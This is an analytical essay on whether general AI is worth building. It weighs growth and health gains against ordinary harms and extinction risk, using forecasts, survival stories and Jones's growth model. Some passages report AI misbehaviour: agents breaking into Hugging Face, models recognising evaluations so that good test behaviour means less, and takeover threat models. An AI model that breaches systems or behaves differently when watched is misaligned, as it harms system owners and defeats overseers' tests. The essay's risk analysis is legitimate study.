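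The literature on AI and energy is more favorable than it should be. Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that 82 percent were positive. Most studies looked at a particular application, often one designed to save energy, such as a smarter electricity grid. Only 11 percent looked at systemic effects, and 53 percent of those were positive. Fewer than 5 percent of the studies considered water.

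A systemic study can capture the rebound effect, in which people use more of something because efficiency has made it cheaper. If AI halves the energy needed per unit of output but output triples, total energy use rises by 50 percent. The harm depends on where the energy comes from, which governments can influence.

### Whether these harms could cancel the benefits

The previous section's estimate of B for an American with 40 years to live was 2.7 years of present welfare from a 19 percent rise in output, plus five years from better health. Over those 40 years, ordinary harms would have to lower everyone's wellbeing by about 7 percent to cancel the 2.7 years, or by 19 percent to cancel all 7.7. No harm measured so far is nearly that large, and the jobs gap, at about four days per worker, is several hundred times too small.

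Inequality is the most likely way for an ordinary harm to become that large. Suppose the richest tenth of people receive 40 percent of income. AI then raises total output by 19 percent, but the other nine-tenths lose a fifth of their income and the richest tenth receive the rest, which raises their income by about 78 percent. If each doubling of income adds equally to wellbeing, average welfare falls by as much as if everyone's income had dropped 13 percent. Over 40 years, that is a loss of 1.9 years of present welfare, whereas an equal division would have produced a gain of 2.7 years.

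The five years of health would still leave B at 3.1 if people outside the richest tenth could afford the treatment. With V at 40 years, the break-even risk would fall from 16 to about 7 percent. So ordinary harms could plausibly cancel the economic gains and turn an acceptable gamble into an unacceptable one, but they would be unlikely to outweigh a large medical benefit shared by everyone.

This harm is also one that a government could correct. Output is 19 percent higher, so taxes could in principle redistribute enough to make everyone better off. Whether a government would do this is a political question that divides people who regard AI's ordinary harms as temporary from those who expect them to grow.

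### Harms that fade and harms that compound

Optimists can point out that in earlier waves of technology, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note, people stayed employed and real wages rose. The present adjustment also looks gentler than a wave of layoffs. Firms are mostly leaving posts unfilled, and a 22-year-old can change plans more easily than a 55-year-old, although a bad start may depress earnings for years. Other harms have remedies too. Lawsuits can push companies to make chatbots safer, and pollution taxes can limit energy use. Growth would help pay for all of this.

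By contrast, Müller and Spielkamp describe how human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to coordinate, and humanity then cannot deal with threats to its existence. O'Neill and colleagues give a shorter version, in which AI-generated misinformation weakens institutions, which then supervise AI less well. The optimists' remedies all depend on courts, voters and regulators. If AI weakens their ability to act, the usual reason for expecting harms to be temporary no longer applies.

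A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Start with a harm that costs 1 percent of everyone's wellbeing in its first year, and add up the cost over 40 years:

| What happens to the harm each year | Total cost over 40 years, in years of present welfare |
|---|---|
| Institutions reduce it by 20% | 0.05 |
| Weakened institutions reduce it by only 2% | 0.28 |
| It grows by 5% | 1.2 |

The harm that grows does 24 times as much damage as the one that institutions reduce quickly, though both start at the same level. The two would be hard to tell apart in the first year or two, which is a reason not to take much comfort from the small numbers of 2026.

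There is little evidence yet for the compounding case. Müller and Spielkamp say their argument needs empirical research. In the review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues, 64 percent of the studies on social cohesion, a category that includes misinformation and concentrated power, were conceptual. Some kinds of decay would also be hard to measure before they happened. For example, a government might listen less to its citizens once it relied on machines rather than taxpayers for revenue.

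Compounding harms would matter most if they raised the probability of catastrophe. If V is 10,000 years, raising p by a tenth of a percentage point loses about 10 years of present welfare, more than the whole 7.7 years of income and health. If V is 40 years, the loss is about 17 days. People who care about the distant future therefore have an additional reason to worry about misinformation and weak regulators, even if the direct harm is slight.

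### The post-growth argument

O'Neill and colleagues blame the economic system in which companies develop AI. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing higher GDP and aim directly at wellbeing, equality and a sustainable environment. They think firms that compete for profit and speed will produce AI that serves profit and speed, and that solving the technical problem of alignment would not solve this economic problem.

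They hold that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met, which would shrink the 2.7 years of benefit from higher output, at least in rich countries. They also doubt that more knowledge would solve problems such as climate change, because renewable energy is already cheaper than fossil fuels and the obstacles are vested interests and politics. On the harm side, they expect the rebound effect to outweigh AI's efficiency gains if growth becomes explosive.

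As a remedy, they propose satisficing, which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any single goal to the extreme. An economy run this way would try to give everyone enough food, health care and education while keeping emissions and water use below fixed ceilings. For AI, they recommend caps on data centers' energy use, democratic or nonprofit ownership of AI companies, and a job guarantee funded by productivity gains. They also favor AI that people use as a tool over AI that acts on its own.

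The caps are the most convincing part. A tax on energy raises its price but doesn't limit how much people use, whereas a cap limits the total however fast output grows. A cap has to cover enough of the world, or data centers will move to places without one. A country can adopt a cap without giving up growth, so the rebound effect is an argument for limiting pollution and resource use, and only indirectly an argument against growth.

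Other parts of the argument are weaker. Starting as a nonprofit did not keep OpenAI out of the AI race. O'Neill and colleagues find it harder to imagine disaster from an AI told to provide enough for everyone than from one told to maximize GDP. They may be right, but a system with modest targets might still take extreme steps to make sure it meets them, and people could lose control of AI even if nobody had told it to maximize GDP. Post-growth policies might slow the race, which could help a great deal if more time makes AI safer.

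The claim about income matters most in weighing AI's benefits against its risks, and its strength depends on who gets the output. O'Neill and colleagues themselves say that billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. Higher output could give those people clean water and enough to eat, and post-growth writers direct their criticism of GDP at wealthy nations. The 2.7 years would be too low a figure for the poor if AI's gains reached them, but far too high for nearly everyone if the gains stayed with the owners of data centers in rich countries.

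## The argument that unaligned general AI outweighs everything else

People could recover from most of AI's ordinary harms, but not from extinction. Many researchers therefore think that one term in the formula for net value, p × (V + B), matters more than all the others together. Their argument has five steps:

1. People will build general AI unless something prevents it.
2. That AI may be unaligned.
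3. Unaligned general AI could kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its future.
4. This loss would be far greater than any ordinary benefit of AI.
5. So the risk of catastrophe decides whether general AI is worth building.

Multiplying the probabilities in steps 2 and 3 gives p. If general AI has a 20 percent chance of being unaligned, and unaligned AI has a 25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, p is 5 percent. Step 4 assumes that the AIs replacing us would not have valuable lives.

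### The strong form and the weak form

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put p close to 1. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers don't really choose an AI's goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue once it is far more capable. They compare this with evolution, which favored ancestors who ate high-calorie food but produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners. An AI whose goals had drifted similarly would have its own uses for the land and energy that keep people alive. Humanity would also get only one attempt, because methods that work on weak systems might fail on the first one strong enough to kill everybody.

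If they are right and p is 95 percent, going ahead makes sense only if B is more than 19 times V. For people now alive, V is 40 years, so AI would have to offer them gains worth more than 760 years of present welfare. They could reasonably refuse that gamble even if they didn't care about future generations.

The weaker form of the argument can hold with a p of only a few percent, but only if the future at stake is longer. If B is 7.7 years, the earlier estimate of the benefit from higher income and better health, a 5 percent risk outweighs it once V exceeds about 146 years, and a 1 percent risk does so once V exceeds about 760. Anyone who counts only people now alive would still accept a risk of up to 16 percent. Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a related result in *The Economics of p(doom)*, using an economic model in which people would sometimes prefer never to develop such AI.

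### Four ways humanity might survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reduce the argument to two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then look for ways either premise could turn out false. Destruction here means extinction, near-extinction or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. A world in which AIs govern but leave people largely free counts as survival. They consider survival over a few thousand years, which is harder than survival over a century.

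The first survival story is a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. Perhaps language models cannot learn to plan, or will run out of human writing to learn from. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI may soon help improve AI, and that millions of systems no smarter than people could be dangerous if they controlled the economy and weapons.

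Recent events have also made a plateau less likely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Two of these problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, were solved within about a year.

The second story is a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the dangerous research. The ban would have to hold for thousands of years, against the interests of every company and government that could gain by breaking it. Such a ban might come about through moral reflection, as the abolition of slavery did, or after an accident, as when the Hindenburg disaster ended the age of airships. But air pollution kills about 7 million people a year, and governments have not banned the machines that cause it.

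Cappelen and colleagues describe one obstacle as too few people seeing the danger. They quote an interview in which Dario Amodei said there was no "clear and present danger" yet. By September 2026 he had changed position, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) he called on AI companies to slow down. In June the US government had suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts now see a 50 percent chance that the US, UK or EU will restrict the first release of some AI system by 2030. All this falls far short of a lasting ban. A proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues for an international halt led by the United States and China comes closer, but no government has adopted it.

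In the third story, alignment, powerful AI exists but has no reason to destroy us. An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would meet this condition. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that developers would stop there, because a company would have no use for an AI that ignores people and would build another. They also point out that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and less human interference.

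Their other argument is weaker. They expect AI to come into conflict with humans because companies will build AI workers that promote one firm's success at other people's expense. But companies already employ people to do that, and the resulting conflicts rarely kill anyone. The danger comes from an AI that pursues such a goal without the limits human employees observe.

The last story is oversight, in which people detect and disable any AI that plans to destroy them. Every method depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch. Even a 0.1 percent chance of fatal failure each year adds up to 63 percent over a thousand years, though only about 5 percent over fifty. Safety measures may also fall behind for a while whenever AI gains a new ability. And if oversight works, developers will use the added safety to build more powerful AI.

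Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of failure. Each percentage in the middle four columns below is the chance that a story succeeds, given that the ones to its left have failed. The last column, which is not in their paper, leaves out the two plateaus.

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed | The same, if extremely powerful AI exists |
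|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% | 81% |

The strong optimist's and the pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of nine for each story, but because the four probabilities are multiplied, their estimates of the overall risk differ by a factor of 6,561. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 percent. Someone who gives the plateaus a combined 80 percent chance would still have to give alignment and oversight a combined chance of more than 75 percent to put the risk below 5 percent.

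The percentages are illustrative, and the method favors whichever side has to succeed only once. Adding a fifth way to survive would lower every total. So would listing the steps an AI would have to complete to kill everyone and multiplying their probabilities.

The last column matters more than the one before it when deciding whether to build. If someone gives humanity good odds because they expect a ban, those odds are no reason to feel relaxed about going ahead. The moderate optimist's figure, for example, rises from 6 percent to 25 percent once extremely powerful AI exists.

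### What forecasters have said

The largest survey is by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who in 2023 questioned 2,778 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences. On one wording of the question, the median estimate of the chance of something as bad as extinction was 5 percent, but answers varied widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2 percent for that wording, which 1,321 people answered. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance at 10 percent or more. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not yet released the results in October 2025.

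The 169 participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made their forecasts over several months, from June to October 2022, whereas a survey answer may take a few seconds. They forecast in four stages, with incentives to be accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the participants were experts on particular dangers and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Rose Hadshar gives the results for AI in a post written with the institute.

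The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In May and June 2026, LEAP asked experts about catastrophes that kill more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. They answered for two scenarios: one in which AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

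| Source | Forecasters and date | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Hadshar | Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Hadshar | AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100, slow progress | Median 2% |
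| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 2026 | The same, rapid progress | Median 10% |

Some people who have worked on the technology give much higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026). Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave a 10 percent chance of an AI takeover within a year and nearly 50 percent within three years if AI companies fail to act, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026). Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites a reported estimate from Marcus Williams of OpenAI of 70 percent within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.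 By contrast, Growiec and Prettner give the AI researcher Yann LeCun's estimate as 0 percent.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because these people are estimating different things. A war in which AI-controlled weapons killed a billion people would count in the 2026 panel's estimate but not in the 2022 tournament's. A loss of control that killed no one would count only in the AI researchers' estimate.

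*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a much lower bar for catastrophe. It counts a financial loss of $100 billion, and a single hurricane can cost that much. In late 2025, 272 experts revised their answers over three rounds, and on average they put 18 of 24 AI risks above a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030.

Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average estimate of 50.5 percent beforehand, while AI researchers had averaged 16.2 percent on nearly the same question. People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to attend such an event. The same bias probably affects expert panels. In the 2022 tournament, 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes extinction risk unusually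 seriously, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

Estimates of extinction risk can depend more on the format of the question than on what people believe. When the tournament's organizers surveyed the public, the median estimate was 5 percent in one format and 1 in 15 million in another. Experts are presumably less suggestible, but they too have little practice at distinguishing a probability of 0.1 percent from one of 1 percent.

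Some disagreement would remain even if everyone answered the same well-designed question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts know little about the basic ideas of AI safety. Growiec and Prettner describe two camps in Field's survey. One sees AI as a tool that people control, and the other sees it as an agent that they might not control. Someone in the first camp can find step 2 of the argument almost unintelligible. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in forecasts among LEAP's experts to disagreement between people, and the other half to each person's own uncertainty.

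These differences make it unwise to average the numbers. The 2026 panel's 10 percent is probably the best match for the break-even formula, because it is conditional on something like general AI existing. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent includes futures in which nobody builds general AI before 2100, and they made that forecast before ChatGPT came out. The 10 percent is still an imperfect match, because it covers disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, which is easier than killing everyone.

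The overall risk also depends on how likely rapid progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that LEAP's experts gave the rapid scenario a weight of 23 percent in 2025. The institute later corrected its description of that figure, because the question had asked experts to predict other panelists' views. If the risk is 10 percent under rapid progress and 2 percent otherwise, a 23 percent weight on rapid progress gives an overall risk of about 4 percent. The panel expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred, which suggests that 23 percent may be too low.

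### What 2026 adds

In August 2026 the evaluator METR published an investigation of how OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei warned that a more capable swarm of agents with similar misalignment "could have caused catastrophic damage", and worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Downes (2026) quotes these warnings in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary with the same title as Amodei's essay, but doubts that the measures Amodei proposes would deal with the risk.

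The incident is fairly strong evidence for step 2, since the agents did something their developer had not intended. It is weaker evidence for step 3. Amodei's example was hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would be a historic disaster but a recoverable one. People also discovered and investigated the break-in, so oversight failed at first and then partly worked.

AI companies have also reported that newer models more often recognize when they are being tested, which makes good behavior in tests less reassuring. Suppose that 10 percent of models are unaligned and that aligned models always pass. If unaligned models cannot recognize the test and pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is unaligned from 10 to about 2 percent. If they can recognize it and pass 90 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 9 percent.

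People who accept this evidence still disagree about how hard it would be to make AI safe. Amodei believes it can be done. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, which had earlier published the scenario *AI 2027*. According to the group's later *AI 2040*, *AI 2027* predicted that the race to build superhuman AI would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

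### How exact the probability has to be

These numbers are guesses, as critics often object, but that doesn't always matter. If V is 10,000 years and B is 7.7 years, the break-even risk is about 0.08 percent. LeCun's estimate is below that, but every estimate in the table of forecasts, including the superforecasters', is above it. If B is 50 years, the break-even risk is 0.5 percent, and the superforecasters' estimate falls just below it while the other groups' estimates stay above.

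For people who count only those now alive, the decision depends on whose guesses they believe, because their break-even risk of 16 percent lies between the panels' medians and the figures from Irving and Christiano.

The main gap in the dominance argument is that steps 1 to 4 cover only the danger that AI adds, and AI might also remove other dangers. If it would, the risk of catastrophe still outweighs everything else when V is very large, but it may be a reason to build AI.

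With rapid AI progress, experts on the 2026 panel put the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15 percent, and AI accounted for about two-thirds of it. With slow progress, AI accounted for roughly 30 percent of the total, so an AI risk of 2 percent implies a total of about 7 percent. On these estimates, rapid progress roughly doubles the total risk, while the risk from everything else stays at about 5 percent. Combining medians gives only approximate results, but the calculation shows no sign that these experts expect AI to make the rest of this century safer on balance.

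### Pascal's mugging

Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save 10³⁰ lives in return. You think the chance that the stranger will do so is 1 in 10²⁰. The expected number of lives saved is then 10 billion, so a person who always maximizes expected value should hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. It is an example of fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a good enough outcome is better than any certain benefit, however large.

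The journalist Dylan Matthews accused people worried about AI of reasoning this way, after hearing some of them say at a conference that reducing the risk would be worthwhile however small the chance of success. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* points out that Yudkowsky, who invented Pascal's mugging, offered it as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice. More importantly, uncertainty about a probability does not make the probability tiny. The post also quotes a comparison with volunteering in a US presidential campaign, where one volunteer has perhaps one chance in 100,000 to one in 10 million of changing the result, and nobody calls volunteering irrational for that reason alone.

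A reader replied that Matthews had instead meant the chance that a $1,000 donation to AI research would save humanity. Nobody knows whether that chance is one in a million or one in 10¹⁵, and a donation could even do harm. This is a good point about donations, but for humanity's decision whether to build general AI, the relevant probability is p itself. It isn't fanatical to insure a home against fire, and the yearly chance of a house fire is slightly lower than even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

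Fanaticism becomes a problem when V is enormous. If V is a trillion years of present welfare, the break-even risk is less than 1 in 100 billion. A person who opposed AI over a risk that small would be much like the victim of the mugging. They would also have to take seriously an equally small chance that AI saves humanity from something else.

One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as 1 in 10,000. The estimates from the surveys and panels would still count. But people can divide a large risk into small ones that each fall below the threshold. A company that each day took a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing everyone would stay below it every time, yet would have an 84 percent chance of killing everyone within a century. Putting an upper limit on V avoids this problem, but requires an explanation of why lives beyond the limit add nothing.

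### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that the higher one thinks existential risk is, the less valuable it usually is to reduce it now. His objection does not depend on rejecting expected value or the moral importance of future people.

Suppose every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same probability of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth as much as four centuries of human life, because people will probably not survive longer than that. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999 centuries.

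Suppose someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f without changing later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of those that follow. The gain is the product of the two, f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Halving a 20 percent risk and halving a 2 percent risk are therefore both worth half a century, which is a large benefit but less than trillions of lives.

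If people instead reduce the risk by a fixed amount, the effort is less valuable when the risk is high. Removing one percentage point is worth 50 years when the risk is 2 percent, but only 5 years when it is 20 percent.

The astronomical figures do not hold while risk stays high, even if the future gets better. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of the present century. At a risk of 0.2 percent, the same proportional cut is worth nearly 50,000 times that value. Even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, with no growth in value, is worth only five-ninths of a century if the risk starts at 20 percent.

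The exception is a time of perils, a limited period of high risk followed by safety. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is 20 percent a century during the perils. The figures below are in present centuries:

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
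| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the argument requires that the dangerous period be short and that the period after it be nearly free of risk. A person with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of one weekend should spend almost anything to survive it. If that daily risk lasts all year, they will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

Thorstad doubts that such a time of perils is ahead. If humanity became wiser and united under a world government, that government would have more reason to spend on safety, but hardly enough to make risk fall a thousandfold. India and China each already contain over 15 percent of the world's population, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either of them has now. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000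 a century, and a few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth.

Thorstad's result undermines appeals to trillions of future lives, but the weaker form of the argument can still hold without them. If the risk from everything except AI stayed at 7 percent a century forever, V would be about 1,330 years. With B at 7.7, the break-even risk would be 0.6 percent, well below the researchers' median of 5 percent. With B at 50, it would be 3.6 percent, much closer to that median.

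Uncertainty about future risk also restores much of the large V. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that risk stays at 7 percent a century and a 10 percent chance that it soon falls to 0.01 percent. The future is then worth about 101,000 years on average, nearly all of it from the less likely case. Anyone who rejects that answer has to explain why a 10 percent chance of lasting safety is too high or why it should not count in full. It is hard to dismiss the answer as fanaticism, because 10 percent is not a tiny probability.

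Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils, for example by helping a single authority to manage every other danger. Including it would change the calculation more than anything else in the paper. If aligned AI cut the risk from 7 percent to 0.1 percent a century, and nothing else could ever do so, the future with AI would be worth about 99,900 years and the future without it only 1,330. Humanity should then accept a risk from AI of up to 99 percent rather than never build it. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) similarly holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

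But building AI later is also an option. At 7 percent a century, we would lose less than 4 percent of that future by waiting 50 years, so waiting would be worthwhile if it lowered p from 10 to 5 percent. wolajacy answers that a pause would frighten off investors and that progress would be hard to restart. So anyone who believes both that we live in a time of perils and that AI is the way out of it has to judge how likely a pause is to become permanent.

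## How much extinction risk economic growth is worth

So far B, the gain from AI if all goes well, has been either a placeholder or the value of a single rise in output. Growth that continued for decades would be worth more, and economists have built models to calculate how much extinction risk it could justify. The best known is by Charles Jones, published first as a working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), and then in *American Economic Review: Insights* (Jones, 2024). Depending on the assumptions, the acceptable risk ranges from almost nothing to more than 90 percent. Much of that range comes from the assumption about how much extra money benefits people who already have plenty.

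### What more money is worth to the rich

An extra $1,000 does more for someone living on $20,000 a year than for someone living on $200,000. Economists use a number called γ (gamma) to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value as a person consumes more. It describes the curvature of utility, the model's measure of wellbeing. When a person's consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls to half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

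If γ is 1, a case known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so wellbeing can rise without limit. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. Those additions shrink so fast that they have a finite sum, and even infinite consumption would only bring wellbeing up to a ceiling. In symbols:

u(c) = ū + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), if γ is above 1

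Here c is consumption per person, with today's US average set to 1. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū determines how much better than death it is to be alive. Jones chooses ū to match what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of dying. For this he uses the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

u′(c) is the value of a little more consumption. A year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6 today. That makes ū equal to 6 with log utility and 7 with γ at 2. In the second case a year of average American life has a utility of 6 and the ceiling is 7, so unlimited wealth would make the year only a sixth better.

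### When to switch the AI off

Imagine a planner who decides for everybody and wants the highest expected wellbeing. The planner can run an advanced AI for T years. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g, but each year also brings a probability δ of extinction. Consumption therefore ends up at e^(gT) times its starting level, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). For simplicity, Jones makes all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. Expected welfare is

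EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where N is the population and ρ is the discount rate. Both multiply the gains and the losses equally, so neither affects the best choice of T.

Running the AI for one more year costs a probability δ of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g × c × u′(c). Dividing both by c × u′(c) shows that the extra year is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is smaller than g. The planner should stop when

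v(c) = g/δ

This point eventually comes because v rises as people get richer. They have a better life to lose and less use for more money.

Jones assumes that AI raises annual growth (g) to 10 percent, five times the long-run US rate. If the annual extinction risk from running the AI (δ) is 1 percent, it should run until the value of a year of life (v) reaches 10 years of consumption, compared with 6 today. The growth this takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer, which is measured by γ. With log utility (γ = 1), v = 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. With γ = 2, v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

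| γ | Years the AI runs | Consumption is multiplied by | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If δ is 2 percent, the planner should stop the AI when v reaches 5. But v is already 6, so for all of these values of γ, the planner never switches the AI on.

That last result is sensitive to the consumption figure. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts US consumption at $56,000 per person, which would reduce v to about 4.5. With log utility, the planner would then run the AI for about five years even at a yearly risk of 2 percent, accepting a total risk of about 10 percent.

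Jones describes the two hazard rates as "completely made up", but with γ at 2, the total risk accepted never exceeds about 5.4 percent, whatever the value of δ. This is because a safer AI runs for longer, but the planner soon has little left to gain. With log utility, the total keeps rising as the AI gets safer, toward a limit of 63 percent. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, the planner would run the AI for 940 years and accept a 61 percent chance of extinction. Consumption would by then have multiplied by a number with 41 digits, and it is hard to believe that each further doubling of consumption would still improve people's lives as much as the first.

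The simple model also has no growth once the AI is off. Tom Houlden's 2024 EA Forum post, *'The AI Dilemma'*, adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and spreads the risk over time. With γ close to 1 and the same 10 percent growth and 1 percent risk, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the accepted risk from about 31 to 14 percent. With γ at 2 or 3, the planner no longer runs the AI at all.

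A rough calculation with γ at 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent shows why. Without other growth, a year of AI gives everyone 10 percent more consumption forever, worth 5 years of today's consumption, but carries a 1 percent chance of losing a future worth 300 years of it. The gain of 5 years is larger than the expected loss of 3. With ordinary growth, AI adds only 8 percentage points, and they go to people who would have become rich anyway. The gain falls to 2 years, while the future at stake grows to 325 and the expected loss to 3.25. However, Houlden finds that ordinary growth would make only a modest difference if AI delivered 30 percent growth.

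### A gamble taken once

Jones's second model already includes ordinary growth. The planner either adopts AI permanently or never does, and all the danger comes at the moment of adoption, so the model needs no hazard rate. The break-even risk, p*, is the largest one-time risk the planner would accept.

Future wellbeing in this model depends on an effective discount rate, k. It equals the planner's discount rate, minus the birth rate, plus the yearly death rate. Jones sets it at 2 percent, of which 1 point is mortality. With γ at 2, total welfare per person alive today is

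U = 7/k − 1/(k + g)

The first term is the value of the future if everyone lived at the ceiling from the start, and the second is the shortfall until people reach it. With ordinary growth of 2 percent, U is 350 − 25, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, U is 350 − 8.3, or 341.7. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

A year of present welfare is 6 of these units, so V is 54 years and B is 2.8 years. Growing at five times the usual rate forever is therefore worth about as much as the one-off 19 percent rise in output, which was worth 2.7 years under the earlier dollar method. One reason the two values are so close is that the dollar method didn't account for extra money adding less to people's welfare as they grow richer.

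The row for γ = 1.5 in the next table comes from Jones's formula but is not in his paper. It is included because harsimony (2024) puts measured values at around 1.5 in the LessWrong post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, and Growiec and Prettner use 1.5 in their preferred case.

| γ | B from 10% growth, in years of present welfare | p* with 10% growth | p* with infinite consumption at once | p* with 10% growth and half the mortality |
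|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 31 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 6.3 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds little when γ is 2 or more. With γ at 2, it raises wellbeing by 25 units, but 10 percent growth already provides two-thirds of that gain, and extinction would still forfeit the 325 units that people would have had anyway. With log utility, where γ is 1, infinite consumption means infinite wellbeing, so the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing, which fits with economists' usual preference for values of γ above 1.

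The ceiling may be too rigid. Houlden relays the economist Philip Trammell's point that unlimited money buys a better life now than it would have a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy, such as antibiotics. If AI immediately raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, and nothing else ever would, the break-even risk with γ at 2 would rise from 4.9 to 17 percent. But ordinary progress also produces new goods, so the benefits of AI should include only those it brings sooner or that nobody would otherwise have invented.

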